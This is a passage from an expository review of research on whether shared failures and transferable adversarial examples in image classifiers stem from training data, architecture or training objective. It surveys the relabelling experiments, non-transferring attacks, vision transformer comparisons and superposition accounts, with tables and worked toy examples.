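Models can also be related through their training examples alone. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. If the OpenAI model made a systematic mistake in those examples, Alpaca could have learned it. Correcting the examples would remove the mistake from Alpaca, so its failure would have a data cause. But the OpenAI model might have made the mistake because of its own architecture or objective. The same failure can therefore have an architecture cause in one model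 and a data cause in another model trained on its output.

Statistical tests can help determine whether two models with public weights share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, uses the fact that renumbering a network's units, and rearranging the weights to match, leaves its answers unchanged. If two networks began from separate random weights, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned copy mostly keeps the order of the model it came from.

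The test measures how similar two models' weights are, then repeats the measurement many times with one model's units randomly renumbered. If the original order gives a closer match than almost all the random ones, the models probably have a common origin. Similar training text alone can't produce a match, because the comparison is with renumbered copies of the same model. Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 210 pairs of open models and correctly identified every related pair.

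One method for finding inherited parts works even when the models have different architectures. It detected layers that Mistral 7B shares with StripedHyena 7B. A failure common to those two models would look like transfer across architectures, when both could have inherited it from the same weights.

These tests need access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. They also detect only a common starting point, so they would miss a model trained from scratch on another model's answers. For closed models, researchers can look for unusually high agreement on wrong answers as a sign that the models are related. But they can't then treat agreement among the remaining models as new evidence about data, because they used agreement to decide which models were unrelated.

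### Varying what models share

Researchers can be surest of what models have in common when they choose the shared components in advance. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Picking on the Same Person*, which studies what happens when many institutions use similar systems to make decisions about people. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with common training data or a common base model will tend to fail the same individuals. Kim and colleagues describe their work as partly a large-scale study of this hypothesis, but they had to use whatever components the released models already shared.

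Bommasani and colleagues measured homogenisation by dividing the rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no more joint failure than chance predicts. The largest possible ratio depends on accuracy, so comparisons between settings with very different accuracies need care. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the ratio can reach 10, but if each fails 50%, it can't exceed 2.

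Using standard datasets for research on algorithmic fairness, researchers compared systems trained on the same examples with systems trained on separate ones. Sharing examples reliably increased joint failure. Because the researchers controlled the sharing, this is direct evidence that common data can make models fail together. However, the separate examples came from the same datasets, so the experiment tested the effect of sharing particular examples rather than the effect of drawing on similar sources, which is closer to the situation of two companies that each gather their own web text.

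Results for shared base models were mixed. In tests with both images and language, the amount of joint failure depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the base model to each task. Knowing that two systems share a base model is therefore not enough to predict how much their failures will overlap.

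## Adversarial examples that transfer and the case for a data cause

Ordinary shared errors are hard to interpret, partly because some test items are difficult for every model or have wrong labels. Adversarial examples mostly avoid this problem because each is a slightly altered copy of an image that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and experiments published in 2019 linked this to patterns in the training data.

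### Early explanations of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a network f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

To test whether such changes transfer, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images in half and trained three small fully connected networks. Two learned from the first half and had different layer sizes. The third learned from the second half and had the same layer sizes as one of the others. The smallest changes that fooled one network fooled another between 5% and 26% of the time, compared with about 2% for random noise. Transfer became much more common when the researchers enlarged the changes.

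| What the attacked and tested networks share | Error on enlarged attacks |
|---|---|
| Training images but not layer sizes | 96–98% |
| Layer sizes but not training images | 27–43% |
| Neither | 22–50% |
| Random noise of the same size, for comparison | about 3% |

Neither a quirk of one network's weights nor the particular images in one half of MNIST can explain failures that recur in a network trained on the other half. Sharing training images raised the transfer rate far more than sharing layer sizes did. But different layer sizes are only a small change to the architecture, and both halves of MNIST contain the same kind of digits, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of larger changes to the architecture or the data.

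Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the fact that networks behave much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight w and adds up the results, so a change η moves its score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does most damage by moving every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score then moves by

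εmn

ε can be too small to notice while n is very large. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 (an invented figure) and each value changes by 1/255 of its range, the score moves by about 5.9. That is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to 5% in a simple two-class model.

On this account, an attack transfers because it only has to point in roughly the right direction, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two logistic regressions, or simple linear classifiers, that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

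Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linear behaviour explains transfer by altering images of digits to fool a deep network, then giving the same images to two shallow models. When the deep network and a linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The other shallow model, a radial basis function network, is much less linear and responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When it and the deep network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, although some mistakes are more likely than others. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

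They also averaged the predictions of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds, which should remove effects specific to any single run. Attacks built against one of the twelve still produced an error rate of 87.9% in the averaged predictions.

In this explanation, the architecture makes the network vulnerable because its layers are nearly linear, and the data largely determine the weights and therefore the direction of the attack.

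Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the question to models that aren't neural networks. For each of five learning methods, they first trained five models, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. At least 94% of attacks transferred between the logistic regression models, and at least 49% between the neural networks. They then trained one model per method on the same 50,000 digits. The decision tree, which classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87% of the attacks built against the logistic regression model.

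A decision tree has no layers, so nothing specific to neural networks can explain its failures. The type of model clearly matters too, however. The tree and the neural network learned from the same digits, but the tree's error rate ranged from 47% to 89% across the sets of attacks, while the network's never exceeded 38%.

### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many attacks work by altering patterns that really do help to classify photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

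E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[inf_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but loses or reverses its correlation with the label under such an attack.

A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose each of an image's 10,000 pixels contains a clue too faint for a person to notice, +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, hidden in independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless, but the sum of all the pixels, divided by 100, averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker subtracts 0.04 from every pixel of a cat picture, a change that a person also wouldn't notice, the average falls from +2 to −2 and the sign is wrong 97.7%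 of the time.

Ordinary training favors this feature because using it lowers the loss. Two networks trained on similar photographs are therefore likely to learn the same non-robust features, and an attack that reverses those features in one network will often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues consider the linear account incomplete, partly because less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

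### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It had five steps:

1. Train a network on the original photographs in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and compute a tiny change that makes the network assign the photograph to that class.
3. Label the altered photograph with the target class.
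4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. In one version, the researchers chose the target labels at random, so the visible content of a photograph had almost no connection with its label. A network trained on this version still classified 63.3% of the clean test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

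In the other version, each class's target was the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". This is a harder test because the visible evidence is now misleading. A network that learned to call dog shapes "frog" would make the same mistake on clean photographs. The new network classified 43.7% of them correctly and gave the next class on the list for only 16.2%.

The two versions also worked on a simplified ImageNet with nine groups of animals, reaching accuracies of 87.9% and 64.4%. More than half of the original classes in that set are dog breeds, so these accuracies are harder to compare with random guessing.

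The second network's success on clean photographs means that the tiny changes contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and are associated with the correct classes there. If the changes had exploited only accidents in the first network's weights, the second network would have learned to recognise those accidents, which would not have helped it classify clean photographs.

A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed-target version with attacks on an adversarially trained network, which relied less on non-robust features because it had been trained on attacked images. The new network classified only 5.8% of clean photographs correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class on the list. With few non-robust patterns to learn, it learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

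The relabelling experiment shows that the patterns exist, but the definition of a data cause also requires testing what happens when they are missing from the training data. A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to that test. They replaced each training image with a synthetic one that keeps the features an adversarially trained network uses and mostly scrambles the rest, then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. Under a weak attack, it classified 48% of test images correctly, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original photographs. When they made the synthetic images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was below 1%.

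Changing the data while keeping the training method fixed therefore removed part of the failure. But under an attack twice as strong, accuracy fell to 22%, compared with 71% for the adversarially trained network. The synthetic images also came from a network with a different training objective, so it isn't clear that collecting different photographs would give the same benefit.

### Learnability and transfer across five architectures

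Ilyas and colleagues also tested the link with transfer directly. They trained five architectures on a relabelled, fixed-target set they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. They separately measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled set were also more vulnerable to the transferred attacks.

We would expect this result if attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. But there are only five data points, and general similarity to ResNet-50 might produce the same pattern. An architecture that closely resembles ResNet-50 might learn its features more easily and also share more of its failures for other reasons.

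Architecture also affected the result. The ordinary networks in the comparison all learned from the same dataset, but attacks transferred to some more than to others. The data may contain a non-robust feature that some architectures use more than others.

### Attacks built not to transfer

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators each reproduced the relabelling result with their own code. One of them, Nakkiran, then found a kind of attack for which the result fails (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, 2019).

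Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more from new random starting weights. An ordinary attack changes an image to lower the target network's loss on the wrong class t. Nakkiran's attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

The first term pushes the target network f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other networks fᵢ predicting the true class y. He tested the attacks on another ResNet-18 that was not used to make them, then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment.

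| Result | Ordinary attack | Attack built not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gives the same wrong class on a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training: true class on clean photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training: next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The special attacks fool their target almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true labels. Its accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing because it learned to match the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

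Even with ordinary attacks, Nakkiran's new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. When he limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the network gave the true label more often (33.2% against 27.3%). How much a network relies on non-robust features rather than visible ones therefore seems to depend on the details of the attack, although it learned something from the non-robust features in every version with ordinary attacks.

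Nakkiran's networks share the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random starts. The special attacks don't transfer between them, so by the earlier reasoning each one must exploit something peculiar to one training run. But every run may contain many such flaws in different places, and the tendency to develop them could still come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

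Nakkiran's second example shows how the data can create a weakness without containing any non-robust feature. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little random noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule tolerates changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by only 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image.

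A network that has to call one white image "black" and nearly identical ones "white" must change its answer in response to very small changes in the image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

He calls these failures bugs because they come from overfitting, not from a pattern that helps with new images. But the wrong labels are part of the training data, so if correcting them makes the network robust, as the example implies, the weakness has a data cause by the definition used here. Whether an adversarial example is a "bug" or a "feature" is therefore a different question from whether it comes from the data or the architecture.

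Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature too broad to be informative. For any robust feature, one can construct another with the same value on every real image but very different values on inputs right next to those images. Every dataset then has non-robust features under the definition, and whether they matter depends on which functions a classifier is likely to learn. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition includes cases they did not intend. They argue that the fixed-target experiment is stricter, because learning certain artificial kinds of features would not let a network classify clean photographs correctly.

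### Other ways to learn from the wrong labels

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) investigated a weakness in the random-target version of the experiment. A change that pushes a photograph towards "cat" may also add very faint cat-like features, which a person could recognise if they were stronger. Because the labels are otherwise random, no other visible features predict them, so a network might learn from this faint signal.

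Goh measured this leakage with ten linear features that he could prove were robust. A classifier restricted to those features and trained on the random-target set classified 23.5% of clean photographs correctly, so leakage probably explains part of the original 63.3%. It could explain more than this test found, because more complex robust features might also leak. When trained on the fixed-target set, the same kind of classifier got only 6.8% right, worse than guessing.

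In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed the fixed-target set with this problem in mind. Its visible features strongly indicate the wrong class, and a tiny change can't reverse them. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result is better supported. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3%.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images and found accuracies well above chance in all of them. On one set of tissue images, the new network scored 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. But they used random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage.

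*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a different objection, that the new network may simply be copying the old one. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered but mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

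The wrong labels evidently contain a lot of information about the network that produced them. The new network in the relabelling experiment is not independently trained in the sense used here, because the old network's outputs helped train it. Its success alone can't show that it would have found the same features in the original photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant copying features, and that copied features help with clean photographs only if they are useful there. They also pointed to Nakkiran's special attacks. The original network assigns the images these attacks produce to their new labels, just as it does in the ordinary version, yet training on them fails. So matching the original network's answers is not enough, and the type of change to the images also matters.

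Only the transfer tests, in which the second network learned from the original photographs, can provide evidence that separate networks find the same features. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's dataset to their earlier comparison of learnability and transfer, and it fitted the trend that networks learn very little from the examples produced by attacks that hardly transfer.

### How much of the vulnerability transfers

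Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced results from both sides of this dispute. Training on ordinary attacks gave accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on attacks built not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

They also found that ordinary attacks withstand small rotations, crops and similar alterations much better than non-transferring attacks do. After these alterations, 95% of ordinary attacks still produced the target class, compared with only 4% of non-transferring attacks. The correct class returned in 86% of the non-transferring cases. Failures specific to one network seem to depend on a precise arrangement of pixels.

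To estimate how common each kind is, they trained four copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and measured how far an attack moved the copies' average prediction. They scored this movement relative to the typical difference between real images of the two classes, so a score near 0 means the average prediction hardly moved. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that scored below 0.1. It also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that favours weights whose loss rises little when the weights change slightly.

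| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Training with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With ordinary training, most attacks that succeed at the smallest size hardly affect the copies, while nearly all attacks at the largest size affect them. The transfer rate therefore depends heavily on the size of the attack, so a single rate can't describe how much of its vulnerability a network shares with others.

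The comparison with SAM is also a swap experiment, because it changes the training method and keeps the data and architecture the same. SAM made non-transferring attacks less common, but it did not increase the average change needed to alter the features that the copies share. So the training method can affect a network's vulnerability to non-transferring attacks while leaving the rest of its vulnerability largely unchanged.

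Crawford and colleagues call the attacks that transfer manipulations of "data features". Transfer between their networks isn't enough to justify that name, because the networks share an architecture and a training method as well as data, like the second model in the earlier Bayesian example.

In the relabelling experiments, a new network learns something about clean photographs from adversarial changes that transfer, but almost nothing from those that don't. For convolutional networks trained on labelled images, transfer therefore identifies the part of adversarial vulnerability that is tied to predictive patterns in the data.

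The link to the data does not rule out an architecture cause for the same failures. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to attribute adversarial examples to the dataset alone, and they suggest that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features responsible. The training objective may also matter, since *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites work arguing that non-robust features are useful only when networks learn from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which networks store more features than they have units.

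## Where adversarial transfer depends on more than the data

An attack on one model doesn't always fool another, even when both models do well on the same task and both are vulnerable to attack. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found conditions under which attacks do transfer between such models, whatever their designs, but they also built a dataset on which attacks fail to transfer.

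### How far two models' weaknesses overlap

A digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and an attack is a short step away from that point. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions an attacker could step in and still fool a network. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ε the length of the step, and γ the rise in loss needed for a mistake. If the loss rises roughly in a straight line, the number of such directions is

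k = ⌊(ε‖g‖ / γ)²⌋

up to the number of dimensions. If the steepest step raises the loss by five times the necessary amount, for example, 25 perpendicular steps each raise it enough.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44.3 directions fooled the first network, and 24.9 of those (56%) also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.2 and 2.2 (15%). All four networks were trained on the same digits, so the data can't explain why the convolutional pair shares so much less. This may be because the convolutional networks differ more from each other than the fully connected ones, which differ mainly in depth. The counts understate the overlap, because random mixtures of the directions still fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

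Another of their attacks uses no model. It moves every 3 a fixed distance in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and every 7 the same distance in the opposite direction. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98% to 39%, and a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%. Because the direction of the attack comes entirely from the data, these results are good evidence that the data help to explain the weakness. But a convolutional network still classified 76% of the shifted digits correctly, so the architecture affects how much the same shift reduces accuracy.

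### A dataset on which attacks do not transfer

For their counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. The quadratic model could also multiply pairs of pixel values. Both models were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them.

They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image. In images of a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in images of a 7, both were positive or both were negative. Neither pixel alone predicts the digit, so the pair doesn't help a linear model. The sign of their product always identifies the digit, and the quadratic model learned to use it.

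After this change, both models were still vulnerable, but to different attacks. Ordinary attacks on the shape of the digit fooled the linear model, while changing whether the two pixels' signs matched fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

Changing the data stopped the transfer only because one model could multiply pixel values and the other couldn't. Two quadratic models trained on the altered digits would presumably share the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

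### Different wrong answers to the same attack

Transfer rates usually count any mistake by the second model. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also checked whether the second model gave the same wrong answer as the first. It usually did, and the wrong answers matched more often when attacks transferred more often.

Some attacks caused two nearly identical networks to give different wrong answers. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this happened with about 20% of one type of attack. The two networks had the same architecture, training data and starting weights, and differed only because of chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. A different wrong answer is therefore not a reliable sign of a different architecture.

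Waseda and colleagues suspected that one altered image can contain non-robust features of two classes, and that networks rely on these features to different degrees. To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 photograph so that a ResNet-18 classified it as one randomly chosen class and a VGG-16 classified it as another. They then trained new networks on the altered photographs, labelled with either the ResNet's class or the VGG's, as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

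| Labels used for the new training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Class that fooled the original ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Class that fooled the original VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would score 10%. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the images contain useful features of both classes. The new VGG-16's accuracy supports this, but the new ResNet-18 learned almost nothing from the VGG's labels. If repeated runs give the same result, one architecture can learn a feature from these images that another misses.

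They also attacked a ResNet-18 alone, then a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tested both sets of attacks on a VGG-16. Among attacks that fooled both the ResNet and the VGG, the share where both gave the same wrong answer rose from 63% to 80% with the joint attack. However, the joint attack failed on the ResNet in 1,988 of 5,000 cases, compared with 414 for the ResNet-only attack. An attack limited to features that several networks use can't use some features that work on only one of them.

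### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most transfer experiments use fairly similar architectures, because they are all convolutional. Vision transformers differ more, since they cut an image into patches and relate these through attention. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks of both kinds and tested the attacks on 18 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows how often an attack that fooled the source network also fooled the target.

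| Target network | Attack made on ResNet-50 | Attack made on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 11.4% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.9% | 17.0% |
| Inception-V3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 3.8% | 57.6% |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.4% | 29.5% |
| Spiking version of ResNet-34 | 53.8% | 57.3% |

Attacks mostly transfer between networks of the same type. An attack on one transformer often works on another, so transformers aren't simply hard to fool. The last row is a reason not to treat these rates as measures of similarity, though, because the spiking network is probably just fragile. Its units communicate in discrete pulses, and it was converted from a convolutional network, yet the transformer's attacks fooled it slightly more often than the ResNet's did.

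These are popular networks whose training may also have differed. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) offers a closer comparison. Its transformers and its convolutional Big Transfer (BiT) networks were trained in the same two stages, pretraining on a very large collection and then fine-tuning on a smaller one. Across three datasets, attacks on one BiT network fooled a large transformer only 6% to 16% of the time, while attacks on the transformer fooled the BiT network 34% to 48% of the time.

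Architecture is the most obvious explanation for the low rates, but the training data and recipe seem to limit transfer too. Mahmood and colleagues also found that attacks rarely transferred between BiT networks and ordinary ResNets, which are both convolutional. The main difference between them is that only BiT networks had the large-scale pretraining.

The difference between the two directions may come from the kinds of pattern each network uses. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) suggests that transformers are less sensitive to fine-grained, high-frequency patterns, which tend to be specific to one model. An attack on a transformer then has to rely on patterns that other networks are more likely to use.

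A low transfer rate doesn't prove that two networks share no weaknesses. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested attacks made on versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. Each attack aimed at one chosen class out of 1,000, and the table shows how often other networks predicted that class.

| Target network | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source (0.1) | More robust source (1) |
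|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The numbers in the headings are the sizes of the attacks used in training. The source networks have the same architecture, so a change in training alone made attacks on the transformer more than eight times as successful. Springer and colleagues infer that slightly robust networks rely on features that many other networks also use. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 apparently works mainly through features that the transformer ignores, although features that would fool both exist. (With much more adversarial training, transfer falls again, perhaps because the source network then ignores most fragile features.)

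This makes transfer harder to use as a test. Someone who tried only ordinary attacks might conclude that the ResNet and the transformer fail for unrelated reasons, but attacks made with a slightly robust source model would reveal a substantial shared weakness.

### The same images with a different objective

If the data alone made non-robust features useful, a network should benefit from them whatever its training objective. Training networks on the same images with different objectives tests this, because differences in the images can't explain any difference in the results.

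Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, carried out this test with four objectives. One was ordinary supervised learning, in which a network predicts labels. The others use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and different outputs for different photographs.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains a network to fill them in.
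- Diffusion training adds noise to a photograph and trains a network to remove it.

Li and colleagues first used supervised networks to construct two versions of each dataset, one with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They trained a network on each version with each objective, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal outputs. Their measure is

relative usefulness = accuracy with the constructed images / accuracy with natural images

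where both accuracies come from the same objective. They report the worst result among the four objectives.

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Under supervised learning alone, Ilyas and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 correspond to 0.854 and 0.823, so the two kinds of feature had looked almost equally useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular objective. (On Tiny-ImageNet they also list 0.074 for non-robust features under contrastive learning, so the true worst case may be even lower than 0.134.)

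The worst-case figures reflect changes in architecture as well as objective. The supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNet-18s, but masked image modelling used a transformer and diffusion used a third design. Comparing only the two ResNet-18s holds the architecture fixed and still shows a large gap. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept 0.645 of natural accuracy under supervised learning and 0.074 under contrastive learning. These two networks still differed in slightly more than the objective, because the contrastive one trained for ten times as many passes through the data and learned without labels, which are part of the data.

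Li and colleagues have evidence that contrastive learning can pick up faint patterns, even though it crops and recolours its training images heavily. They made another set of noise-like images by attacking a contrastive network. A new contrastive network trained on these reached 60.0% accuracy, while a supervised one reached only 18.7%. Networks trained with either objective can use faint patterns, but mainly those from a network trained the same way.

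Attacks showed the same division, transferring well among a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 but poorly between networks with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the objective matters much more than the architecture. But their supervised networks were all convolutional, and the results with vision transformers suggest that a larger change of architecture would also have reduced transfer.

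How an attacker uses the objective matters too. When Li and colleagues attacked a classifier through the standard contrastive loss, its accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the altered image's internal output away from the original's, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack through the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Part of the apparent gap between objectives therefore comes from details of the attack, and Li and colleagues accept that the division isn't absolute.

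### Features that share dimensions

Superposition could explain how data and architecture jointly produce an attack that transfers. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also slightly changes the readings of others. This interference does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features together.

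An invented network with two features shows how this works. It reports how much fur (x₁) and how much wheel (x₂) a photograph contains, each on a scale from 0 to 1, but it has only one hidden unit, h. If the training photographs show cats and cars separately, the network can store both features in opposite directions:

h = x₁ − x₂

The network outputs h as fur when h is positive, and −h as wheel when h is negative. This is exactly right for any photograph that contains only one of them. If the training photographs nearly always show dogs in cars, fur and wheels occur together, and storing them with opposite signs would cancel them out. The best the network can do then is roughly to output the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, for both. With two hidden units, it could store the features separately whatever photographs it was trained on.

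Now suppose an attacker lowers fur by 0.25 and raises wheel by 0.25. The table shows how much the network's report of fur changes.

| Training photographs | One hidden unit | Two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and wheels rarely together | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Fur and wheels nearly always together | 0 | −0.25 |

Only the combination in the top left makes the network extra sensitive. Changing the photographs or adding a hidden unit removes that sensitivity, so the weakness has both a data cause and an architecture cause. Features interfere because the network's width is limited, and the photographs determine which ones do. Yet the attack would transfer between any two one-unit networks trained separately on the first kind of photograph, because both would learn the opposite arrangement. Someone who saw only this transfer might blame the photographs and never think of widening the network.

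With many features, small overlaps add up. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 other features, changing each of those features by 0.05 can move the first feature's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, tested the idea in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. When fewer features were active at once, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped once, where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, as in the example of fur and wheels. Each feature then interferes with only one other, which probably leaves an attacker less to exploit. Gorton and Lewis describe this as an intervention on superposition, but they changed the data and kept the width at 20.

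Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied both. Their toy networks receive evidence for several classes and must name the class with the most. If vᵢ is the direction in which a network stores evidence for class i, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which it reads the true class and the attacker's class, the best attack changes that evidence in proportion to

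vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

The attack depends only on the angles between directions. Two networks whose directions differ by a rotation therefore have the same weaknesses, even though their weights are different. Attacks found by the usual search closely matched the formula.

Stevinson and colleagues tested how data affect transfer by changing which kinds of evidence tended to occur together, while keeping the design fixed at seven classes and two hidden dimensions.

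| Pattern in the training data | Attacks that transferred between runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class occurs independently | 5% |
| Evidence occurs in fixed pairs of classes | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes on a ring tend to occur together | 98% |

In this toy task, independent evidence lets each run settle on its own arrangement, while the ring pattern pushes nearly every run towards the same one. This is direct evidence that the data can determine whether attacks transfer between separate networks. But the attacks also depend on limited width. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

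The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and checked whether interference between classes predicted how attacks affected classes other than the true and target ones. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. They also found similar interference across runs with different random seeds, which they attribute to visual similarities between the classes. That is plausible, though the runs also shared an architecture.

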